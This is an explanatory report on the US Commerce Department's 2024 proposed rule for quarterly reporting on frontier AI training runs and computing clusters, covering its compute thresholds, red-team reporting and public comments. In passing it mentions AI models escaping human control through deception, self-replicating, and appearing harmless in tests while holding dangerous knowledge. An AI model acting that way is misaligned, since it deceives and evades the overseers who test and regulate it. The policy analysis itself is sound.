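# Quarterly Reporting on Advanced AI Models in the US Commerce Department's 2024 Proposed Rule

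## The executive order and the survey that came before the rule

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department best known for export controls, proposed that companies training the largest AI models report to it every quarter. Owners of the largest computing clusters, groups of machines wired together to work on one job, would also have had to report. The proposal grew out of an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 and a survey BIS sent to AI companies three months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

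| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, giving Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends a mandatory survey to AI developers |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes the proposed rule |
| 11 October 2024 | The period for public comments closes |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |

### Training, operations and capability

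A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fixed sequence of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random and the output is nonsense, so the model is trained, which means searching for better weights.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed the model an enormous body of text, often with images or other data, split into fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process continues for trillions of tokens and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers call the method self-supervision because the text itself contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it.

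After pre-training, a model can continue a text well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers make it more reliable by showing it examples of good answers, or by letting it produce many answers and rewarding the better ones, based on human ratings or automatic checks such as whether code runs. This stage used to take a small share of the computing, but developers have since put far more into it. BIS meant its rule to cover both stages. The draft, published in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's daily journal of rules and orders, defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method, as an example.

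Computing work is measured in operations, each a single arithmetic step by a chip. Executive Order 14110 counted both floating-point operations, which use numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, and integer operations, which use whole numbers. BIS's draft added that multiplying two numbers and adding a third (D = A × B + C) counts as two operations.

From that convention follows a rule of thumb for language models. Passing one token through the model uses each weight in about one multiply-and-add, which is two operations per weight. Working out the corrections to the weights costs about twice as much, so four more. The total for pre-training is roughly

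operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25, operations to train. For models that use only a fraction of their weights on each token, only that fraction counts. Training runs are measured in total operations and clusters in operations per second.

Governments took an interest in the total number of training operations because of a pattern that researchers described around 2020. As developers increase a model's size and training data together, and therefore the number of operations, its errors in predicting text fall along a smooth, predictable curve. Models with lower error have tended to be generally more capable, although nobody can predict from the total which abilities a model will have. The total is also practical for regulators because a developer knows it approximately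 before training begins, from the chips it has booked and how long it plans to use them, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires a working model.

The number of operations used in training is still a rough sign of a model's ability, because better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed total means something different each year. Developers also count operations differently. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, pointed out in its comment on the proposal that several methods of calculating compute were in use (SIIA, 2024). It asked BIS to follow the counting principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had agreed on in the meantime.

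### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act. This 1950 statute lets the President obtain information from industry for the national defense.

Companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models", or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them, had the heavier duty. They had to tell the government "on an ongoing basis" about any current or planned training and how they protected it from physical and cyber threats. They also had to disclose who owned the model's weights, who held them, and how the weights were protected. The order treated theft of the weights separately from sabotage of the training because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

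Developers also had to give the government the results of red-teaming, structured testing in which people try to find a system's dangerous abilities or flaws. The testing was to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce's standards agency, had yet to write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy or spread itself. They also had to describe their countermeasures.

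Cluster owners had to report much less than model developers. They had to disclose that they had acquired, built or possessed a large cluster, where it was, and how much computing power it had. This duty applied to individuals and organisations of any kind as well as companies. The phrase "on an ongoing basis" appears only in the paragraph on model developers, and the word "quarterly" appears in neither paragraph. BIS itself chose the three-month interval later.

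The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be used in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. For example, it might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, or escape human control through deception. Models with technical safeguards against misuse still met the definition.

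The last part of the definition depends on what a model can do, which is a problem for a reporting system meant to cover planned models, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't be tested. To get around this, the order told Commerce to set technical conditions that would determine who had to report. It also supplied provisional conditions to use in the meantime, including a total of 10^26 operations for most models.

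### The survey of January 2024

Commerce met its deadline with a questionnaire. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already ran a programme of industrial surveys under the Defense Production Act. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it had conducted over 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects from healthcare products to communications technology. Most of the surveys ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending. On a public page for other surveys in the programme, BIS cites section 705 of the Act and its own regulations as the authority requiring selected companies to respond.

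BIS issued the AI survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. According to the proposed rule, the recipients were companies that, as far as BIS could tell, were building potential dual-use foundation models or had plans to build them. On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results and other information, and that these developers also had to report large computing clusters. It did not mention a survey. That September, after BIS had described the survey in its proposal, Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) concluded that the White House had apparently been referring to the survey.

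No public copy of the questionnaire is known. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", apparently this one, in a filing about its survey programme, but there is little to learn from the title. The best evidence of what BIS asked is the comment from SIIA, which wanted several questions changed. SIIA referred directly to two subjects in the survey: the benchmarks, or standard tests, that BIS collected to gauge a model's general performance, and the evaluations that developers run to look for dangerous capabilities. It thought the benchmarks were imperfect proxies that could be gamed and were likely to become outdated.

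Other questions have to be inferred from SIIA's complaints. SIIA argued that reporting should cover whether a company had the right safety measures in place "rather than focusing on the concept of a 'pause'" in development or deployment, so BIS had probably asked under what conditions a company would stop. It objected that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release, which suggests that BIS asked about their say in that decision. It also asked to be allowed open-ended, explanatory answers, which suggests that at least some questions offered fixed choices. This evidence comes from a trade association pressing for changes, and it shows only the parts of the survey that its members disliked.

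BIS has not published the names or number of the companies that received the survey, how many answered, or what they reported. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids disclosing the answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. In the proposed rule, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds in September 2024, but that is a forecast of how many would have to report under the rule, not a count of the survey's recipients. It is also unclear whether BIS surveyed any company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own, since its description of the recipients mentions only model developers.

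The survey covered one moment, and keeping the information current would have cost money. The government announced in January that all of the order's 90-day tasks were complete. Yet in March, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked Congress for $5.6 million and three analyst posts to carry out section 4.2, and warned that without them it would be "unable to implement" the section's requirements (*BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2024). About $4.8 million of this was for services from outside government. The two statements are compatible if the January survey was a first round and the request was for the "recurring survey" that the budget document describes.

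The same document proposed cutting $3.9 million from the contracts for BIS's existing industrial surveys, to fit within the spending limits of the Fiscal Responsibility Act. According to the document, those studies typically take 24 to 36 months from detailed survey to final report. The office that runs them was preparing to collect information on AI every three months.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

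The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January exercise a "pilot survey" in its announcement of the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The draft rule kept much of the pilot's procedure. BIS would have added one section to its existing survey regulations and sent its questions under the approval it already held from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that clears federal paperwork.

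In January, BIS had picked the companies and written to them. Under the proposed rule, a company would instead have had to recognise that its activities, or its plans for the next six months, crossed a threshold, and then notify BIS, which would reply with detailed questions. Developers that BIS had never heard of would have had the same duty as those it had already surveyed. This would have extended BIS's reach, though it depended on companies coming forward.

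Under the proposed rule, companies that had fully answered the survey would have reported only additions, updates and changes since January. Any other company with a qualifying model or cluster would also have had to report. After its qualifying activity ended, a company would still have had to file seven more quarterly statements, covering 21 months, affirming that it had nothing new to report.

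The proposed rule was a draft and never became law. A US agency must usually publish the text of a proposed regulation, invite written comments from the public, and consider them before it issues a final rule. Only the final rule creates legal duties, and the agency may heavily rewrite the draft or drop it before then. The short survey of January 2024 was compulsory because BIS could impose it directly under the Defense Production Act, but the more elaborate system meant to replace it never took effect.

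BIS released the proposed rule on 9 September 2024 and published it in the Federal Register two days later, with comments due by 11 October. It invited comments on the whole rule and highlighted a few topics, including data security, the technical thresholds, and the quarterly schedule. It also asked commenters to suggest alternatives to that schedule.

The Commerce Department had issued no final rule when the administration changed. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the rescinding order as Executive Order 14148. Another order, published at the end of that month (Federal Register, 2025), instructed officials to review every action that agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110.

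## Which developers and cluster owners had to report

BIS proposed requiring every "covered U.S. person" to notify it when carrying out an "applicable activity" or planning one within the next six months. The only two applicable activities were training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a very large computing cluster. Whether a company had to report would depend on the computing power it used or owned, with no minimum for revenue, staff or users.

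### Covered U.S. persons

The Federal Register notice defined covered U.S. persons as US citizens and lawful permanent residents, individuals of any nationality located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. The organisations included universities and non-profits as well as companies. The executive order had required individuals to report only computing clusters, the lighter of the two duties. BIS applied both duties to all covered U.S. persons, so an individual American engineer could in principle have had to report a training run.

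The law firm Steptoe inferred that the rule excluded subsidiaries of US companies, because BIS mentioned foreign branches but not subsidiaries. (A branch is part of the company, while a subsidiary is a separate company that it owns.) This is too broad for subsidiaries incorporated in the United States, which are organisations formed under US law, but Steptoe's reading fits the wording for those incorporated abroad, such as in Ireland or Singapore. Under that reading, an American developer could have avoided reporting a run by having a foreign subsidiary conduct it. American staff working on the run would still have been covered U.S. persons, but BIS didn't explain whether an employee "conducts" a run that belongs to an employer.

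Foreign developers were mostly outside the rule. BIS's definition included "any person (individual) located in the United States", which seems to leave out a foreign company that runs a data centre there in its own name, although Steptoe read the definition as including entities located in the United States. If the company worked through an American subsidiary, the subsidiary would have had to report.

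Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked about an American who contributes in their free time to a large open-source project that eventually crosses the threshold. Such a volunteer may not know who began the project or what its plans are, and probably has no control over it. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that it is often unclear who owns or possesses the model in an open-source project, and feared that reporting duties would discourage people from taking part.

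Volunteers alone were unlikely to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training on that scale would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $140 million. Volunteers would probably have needed a sponsor to pay for this, and a US sponsor that ran the training would have been the obvious party to report it.

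### The training threshold

At six operations per weight per token, a model with 500 billion weights crosses 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens. A developer that counted each multiply-and-add as one operation, instead of two as BIS required, would count half as many operations and could train on twice as many tokens before reporting.

BIS gave each operation the same weight in this total, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they work faster but less accurately with fewer bits.

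Operations are harder to count in reinforcement learning, because BIS didn't say whether those used to generate the model's practice answers were part of the training run. CCIA, a trade association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, found the term "training run" unclear and asked BIS to list activities that didn't count. Like SIIA, it also wanted a consistent method for measuring compute.

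### The cluster threshold in chips

A cluster counted if its machines were "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and its theoretical maximum speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". "Transitively connected" means that if A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips calculations involving zeros. It can double a chip's speed in ideal cases, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure, but BIS excluded that figure.

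The provisional test in section 4.2(b) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) had set the networking speed at 100 Gbit/s and counted only machines in a single data centre. Mayer Brown described BIS's threshold as higher than the order's, which is right for the networking speed. But BIS also widened the test by dropping the single-site condition, so two data centres joined by a fast enough link could count as one cluster.

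Nvidia's usual network connections ran at 200 Gbit/s for its A100 chips and 400 Gbit/s for the newer H100s, so the new 300 Gbit/s figure falls between them. BIS didn't specify whether the figure applied to each link or to a whole machine. A server with eight A100s, each with its own 200 Gbit/s connection, would exceed it only if it applied to the whole machine.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Dividing the threshold by that speed gives

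10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5, or about 100,000 chips.

That answer depends on the number format, which BIS did not specify beyond "integer or floating-point operations". On 2 September 2024, a week before BIS released the draft, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online. At Nvidia's more exact figure of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip, such a cluster reaches 9.89 × 10^19, about 1 per cent short of the threshold. With 8-bit numbers, it reaches nearly twice the threshold.

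The effect of the format is just as large for Nvidia's later B200 chip. These figures follow from Nvidia's published peak speeds, without sparsity:

| Number format | H100s needed to reach 10^20 | B200s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | about 202,000 | about 90,000 |
| 16-bit | about 101,000 | about 44,000 |
| 8-bit | about 51,000 | about 22,000 |

The words "for AI training" limit the choice to number formats that developers use for training, but by 2024 those included both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. BIS could have removed the ambiguity by naming a format.

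The two thresholds also applied independently. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster exactly at its threshold would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A cluster half that size would take about two months, and the developer would have had to report the run even though the owner would not have had to report the cluster.

### Cases that fit the definitions badly

A developer might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training a model and later another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total would exceed the threshold of 10^26, though neither stage would do so alone. BIS's definition of training covered both stages, which suggests adding them together. But the duty applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a developer could argue that these were two separate runs. The order's provisional test avoided this problem because it was based on the computing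 used to train a model, not the size of a run.

Counting all the operations used to train a model creates a different problem when someone else did the pre-training. A small company might download a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tune it or train it further with 10^22 of its own. If the earlier operations count, the small company has to report even though it did almost none of the computing. BIS's wording works better here because the company's own run is far below the reporting threshold.

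A developer that trained several separate models with 9 × 10^25 operations each would clearly have had nothing to report, however much computing it used altogether. It is less clear whether a developer would have had to report if it trained one model up to that point, saved it, and resumed training under a new name. BIS included no rule for adding runs together or against splitting them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested as a partial remedy that BIS ask cluster operators about customers who used less computing than the reporting threshold, because this might be a sign of evasion.

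Many developers rent computing power from cloud providers. A US customer that conducted a reportable training run on rented machines would have had to report it, because BIS placed the duty on whoever conducted the training. The provider would have had to report acquiring or building the cluster. Whether the customer also "came into possession" of the cluster is debatable, especially if it had leased the whole site for years.

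If the customer was a foreign company abroad, BIS would have learned of the cluster from the provider but would not have been notified of the training run. BIS had separately proposed in January 2024 that US cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. In its comment on that proposal, CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that BIS would first have to decide which models were "large", and recommended using a compute threshold to do so here too.

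The draft was also inconsistent about clusters that a company already owned. In the explanatory part, BIS described a process for anyone who "possesses" a qualifying cluster. The proposed regulation covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, which are all one-time events. Read literally, it would have exempted a cluster that was finished before the rule took effect. An owner that reported a new cluster could have stopped reporting after filing seven quarterly statements that it had no applicable activities, even if the cluster was still running. SIIA asked whether models and clusters in continuous use needed ongoing reports, and CCIA wanted owners to be able to confirm that a cluster was still operating without describing it again.

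BIS also did not define when an activity counted as planned. Mozilla gave two examples of unclear cases: an early-stage idea at a start-up and a plan without the resources to carry it out. A broad reading would have brought BIS many reports of training runs that never happened, while a narrow one would have let developers wait to report until they had reserved the chips.

The training threshold applied to any AI model, including ones that weren't dual-use foundation models. A company that trained a weather model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to notify BIS, although most of BIS's planned questions were about dual-use foundation models. BIS may not have intended to cover such models, since its request for comments described the threshold as applying to "a dual-use foundation model training run". Probably more important, a dual-use foundation model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations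 would have required no notification, however dangerous it was.

BIS planned a separate survey for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The threshold for these models was 10^23 operations, as the order had specified, which was a thousand times lower than the threshold for other models.

### How many companies and models crossed the thresholds

BIS's September 2024 estimate of zero to 15 companies covered both thresholds together, and BIS described all of these companies as well-resourced technology firms. BIS also noted that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a count by Epoch AI, a non-profit that estimates the computing used to train AI models. The first notifications would therefore mostly have concerned clusters and training runs that had not yet produced a released model.

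The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The paper projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they were in the past.

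Epoch AI's scenarios ranged from about 10 to about 80 models by 2027, and from 61 to 528 by 2030, depending on investment and the number of competing developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) started instead from the total stock of computing available for AI and projected 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028.

Neither forecast directly estimates how many notifications BIS would have received. Epoch AI counted only models it considered notable, and it counted a base model and its post-trained versions as one. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 once because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. It also included foreign models, though the rule would not have covered most of their developers.

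Few models are publicly known to have exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. In Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, from around mid-2025, only two estimates exceed 10^26: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labelled the second estimate speculative and thought the true figure could be as low as half the threshold. It gave no estimate for several other models, including OpenAI's o3. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

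In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training, and therefore reinforcement learning. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov noted that the company's largest models might still exceed 10^26 operations.

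This makes Epoch AI's central projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 look high but doesn't refute it. AI companies usually keep their training totals secret, so there may be many large runs that outsiders don't know about. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, competitors' models would cross 10^26 operations more often than Anthropic's.

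Clusters have clearly grown past their reporting threshold. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is seven times the threshold at 16-bit precision, provided that fast enough networking connects the whole site. Under the proposed rule, BIS might therefore have received a report on the cluster used to train a leading model but not on the model itself.

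### Objections to counting operations

The Center for Data Innovation argued that computing power was a poor measure of risk because some models that required a lot of it could be harmless, while better-performing models that required less could be far more dangerous. It wanted BIS to use performance thresholds and adjust them as the technology changed. Draft guidelines issued in July 2024 by the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had already recommended judging models by their capabilities.

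MIRI supported the rule but accepted much of this criticism. It pointed out that fine-tuning can make a model much better in one area with little extra computing, as can scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing when it runs, as OpenAI had just demonstrated with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This inference compute would not have counted towards the 10^26 threshold.

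Training methods are also improving. MIRI cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held from September 2024 to December 2026, the requirement would have halved more than three times, so a model that once took 10^26 operations would now take about 10^25. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10^25, the figure the European Union already uses. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains in ability to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss capable models.

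BIS expected to update the thresholds, but commenters differed on how they should change. MIRI thought BIS might have to lower them. Mozilla wanted a review at least every six months so that the rule would keep applying to frontier models and not reach a larger group of developers. That would usually mean raising the thresholds. BIS seemed to lean toward Mozilla's view, since it wrote that updates might limit the number of additional companies affected.

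The disagreement is about the purpose of the reports. The threshold had to fall as training became more efficient if BIS wanted to know about every model above a certain level of danger, but it had to rise as training runs grew if BIS wanted to follow only the few most advanced developers. A lower threshold would also have meant more reports, though perhaps not ten times as many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, about twice its forecast for 10^26.

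MIRI wanted to keep the compute threshold because it saw no better option available. This is a strong argument for a rule about planned training. The centre's performance thresholds could have identified a dangerous model after training, but a developer couldn't have used them to decide whether to notify BIS six months before training.

Developers can partly predict a model's performance. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discussed using pre-training loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text, to decide when companies should slow down. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but said it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A count of training operations can include reinforcement learning if the regulator says how to count it.

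## What the government would have been told

The quarterly notification would have been a short email. Under BIS's draft in the Federal Register, it would have had to identify the company's applicable activities, including any planned for the next six months. BIS wouldn't have required the model's name, the number of chips, the training location or the expected finish date. A single sentence saying that the company planned an August training run above the threshold would arguably have been enough.

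Nearly all the substance would have come from a company's answers to questions BIS sent after receiving its notification. The company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS didn't publish the questions, but it listed four topics they had to address. It added that they "may not be limited to" these, so BIS could have asked about other topics too. Elsewhere in the notice, BIS referred readers to its request for comments for the kinds of information it was considering, but that request covers only the reporting schedule, data storage and the thresholds.

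Commenters therefore had to judge the reporting requirement without seeing most of what it would require. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but asked BIS to clarify what information it wanted. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* favoured a lighter rule and asked BIS to draw up the questionnaire through an open consultation.

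### The four topics

BIS's questions had to cover a developer's "ongoing or planned activities" in training and producing dual-use foundation models. That wording would allow questions about a training run's size, length, data and purpose, though BIS mentioned none of these. The questions also had to cover how the developer protected the training process from sophisticated physical and digital threats. An intruder who alters training data or code could plant a hidden weakness in a model without stealing anything.

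Developers would also have had to say who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how they protected them. The owner and the possessor may be different companies, for example when a developer keeps its weights in a cloud provider's data centre. The Center for Data Innovation warned that open-source contributors weren't equipped to track and report ownership and security measures. Once a developer has published its weights, anyone can have a copy, so there is little point in asking how it protects them. BIS made no exception for models with published weights.

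Developers would also have had to report their red-teaming results and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changing the model so that it did better on the tests.

Finally, BIS could ask for other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS presented this as a requirement of the executive order, but the order's list of what developers had to report ended with red-teaming. The wording is broad enough to cover almost anything about a model's safety, including how a company would shut it down in an emergency.

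BIS placed the new requirement in its existing survey regulations, so the general standards for survey answers would probably have applied. Under the regulations reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys*, an answer is inadequate if it gives only aggregate information when BIS asked for specific information. A developer asked for each test result could not have sent only an average. It also could not have refused to answer because of a non-disclosure agreement with a customer or supplier.

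### Red-team results

In the preamble, the explanation that precedes the regulation, BIS asked for red-team results on the same four abilities as the executive order: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

This list is missing from the proposed regulation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed this out in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) and wanted BIS to add the list. The omission matters because a preamble can help explain a regulation but doesn't create duties of its own.

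The list is also narrower than BIS's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and the use of deception to escape human control. BIS's press release described red-teaming as covering all four kinds of weapon. The proposed rule's phrase "relevant AI red-team testing" could include the missing subjects, but a developer might have disagreed with BIS about what was relevant.

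METR found a smaller problem in the wording. BIS asked about measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests", but on some tests, such as those measuring how well a model helps someone develop a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

METR also suggested specific tests. For biology, these included multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge and "human uplift" studies, in which researchers compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. For cyberattacks, it proposed Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It also wanted success rates for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, and measures of how well models could replicate themselves or do AI research.

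METR asked for the uplift studies' methods as well as their results, including the participants' experience, how much time they had, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. Without these details, BIS could easily misread a score. A model that refuses to answer may appear harmless in a test even though it has dangerous knowledge that someone with access to its weights might bring out by fine-tuning it.

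BIS asked for the results of any red-teaming "that the company has conducted" but did not require any. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons could have said so and still complied. A developer that tested more carefully would have had more bad results to report. METR's amendment also covered only tests that companies had run. The Center for AI Policy thought companies might rush to release models without enough testing, and argued that only mandatory safety measures or clearer legal liability would change their incentives.

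### Why BIS wanted the information

BIS justified the questions by the needs of the defense industry, as its authority under the Defense Production Act required. It noted that manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more accurate and manoeuvrable, to improve satellites and radar, and to detect cyberattacks. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products further, and thought US defense companies would need them to remain competitive. The preamble in the Federal Register connects the information to decisions the government might have to make:

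| Information from companies | Decision it would have informed |
|---|---|
| How many companies were developing these models or had the hardware to do so, and what the models were like | Whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model |
| How developers trained models to respond to different inputs and tested their reliability | How far defense products could use the models |
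| Cybersecurity measures, resources and practices | Which models were secure enough for essential products |
| Dangerous abilities that developers had found | Whether to invest in countermeasures and in safeguards against theft or misuse |

*Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a piece by lawyers in Inside Government Contracts, suggested that the government might use the answers to find models it was eager to buy and gaps it might help companies fill. On its page for existing industrial surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises that individual answers will not affect an organisation's eligibility for government funding. BIS didn't say whether this promise would extend to the AI reports.

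Some supporters wanted the information for a different purpose. MIRI's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) lists "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development" as one reason for collecting it, but the draft gave BIS no power to stop a training run. The press release called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The draft set no such standards, so a company could have complied by truthfully reporting that its model was dangerous.

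How much detail the government needs depends on how it will use the reports. Written answers about finished models may be enough to decide which ones a defense contractor can rely on. Officials who wanted to intervene in a training run would need information while it was under way.

### What BIS did not require

Developers would not have had to give BIS access to their models, so officials could have read a company's test results but not repeated the tests or tried others the company had overlooked. BIS also would not automatically have received checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. Evaluators can test a series of checkpoints to find out roughly when a dangerous ability appeared.

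BIS also left out training curves, which show how a model's errors fall during training and can reveal that it is improving faster than expected. BIS didn't require developers to test a model during training either. The passage on red-teaming refers to "any developed dual-use foundation model", which suggests a finished one. Because the topics were only a minimum, BIS could have asked for training curves or early test results in its questions. But it had not committed to doing so, and companies could not have known in advance to keep such records for BIS.

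BIS's AI proposal made no provision for inspections, audits or outside evaluators to check companies' answers. In BIS surveys, a company official typically certifies that the information is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. But section 705(a) of the Defense Production Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the President to inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" and take sworn testimony. BIS's general survey regulations repeat these powers, so BIS might have used them if it suspected a false report.

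None of BIS's four topics mentions clusters, a stranger omission because the executive order required reports on them too. A cloud provider that trained no models of its own would have notified BIS of a new cluster and then received questions that "must address" dual-use foundation models. BIS presumably intended to ask about the cluster as well, and could have done so because its list of topics was open-ended. MIRI recommended making this explicit by adding a fifth topic on the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters.

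MIRI wanted BIS to ask for much more on this topic than the order required. Its questions covered the types and numbers of chips, how much electricity a cluster used, what share of its work was training, and who had bought any hardware the owner had sold in the past six months. MIRI also wanted BIS to ask how an owner would shut a cluster down. It noted that cutting the power during a fire at a French data centre took three hours because the building had no universal cut-off.

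### Proposals to collect more or less

In its comment on the draft, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended that BIS collect the raw data from red-teaming because averages can hide the most worrying results. Suppose, for example, that 100 biology experts test a model and find that it makes obtaining a biological weapon 10 per cent easier on average. Ten of them might have found it 20 per cent easier, while another ten found it no easier. For a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, the ten highest results may matter more than the average. If a company couldn't share its raw data, FLI wanted it to report at least the range and distribution of the results.

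Testers sometimes discard unusual results as one-offs, and Chaudhry wanted companies to report these too, with a note on why the testers thought them unrepresentative. He also asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, covering their field, experience, type of employer and any financial ties to the developer. A reassuring result means less if the testers knew little about biology or stood to gain from the model's release.

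Even complete test data would have come through the company. Chaudhry therefore proposed a confidential channel for employees to contact BIS directly. Employees are likely to be the first to notice a dangerous ability, and may fear reprisals if they raise it internally. He thought the channel would also help when a company was honest but its researchers disagreed about what a result meant. Employees could have used it between quarterly reports too.

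To check reports on computing power, FLI wanted a registry of large groups of advanced chips. Chipmakers would report large sales, data centres would report the chips they held, and developers would report the hardware they had trained on. BIS could then have looked for companies that had enough chips for a reportable training run but had not notified the bureau. FLI later wanted chip sellers to confirm where chips were by measuring how long a signal took to reach each one and return.

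MIRI was more interested in what companies expected to happen next, and asked for their internal forecasts of AI capabilities and details of how they used AI to speed up their own research. Forecasts would have filled a gap, since nobody can red-team a model that is still being planned. BIS already asks for forecasts in some industrial surveys, but tells companies that it regards them as speculative and will use them only for aggregate statistics. It would have had to depart from that practice to use one company's forecast as a warning.

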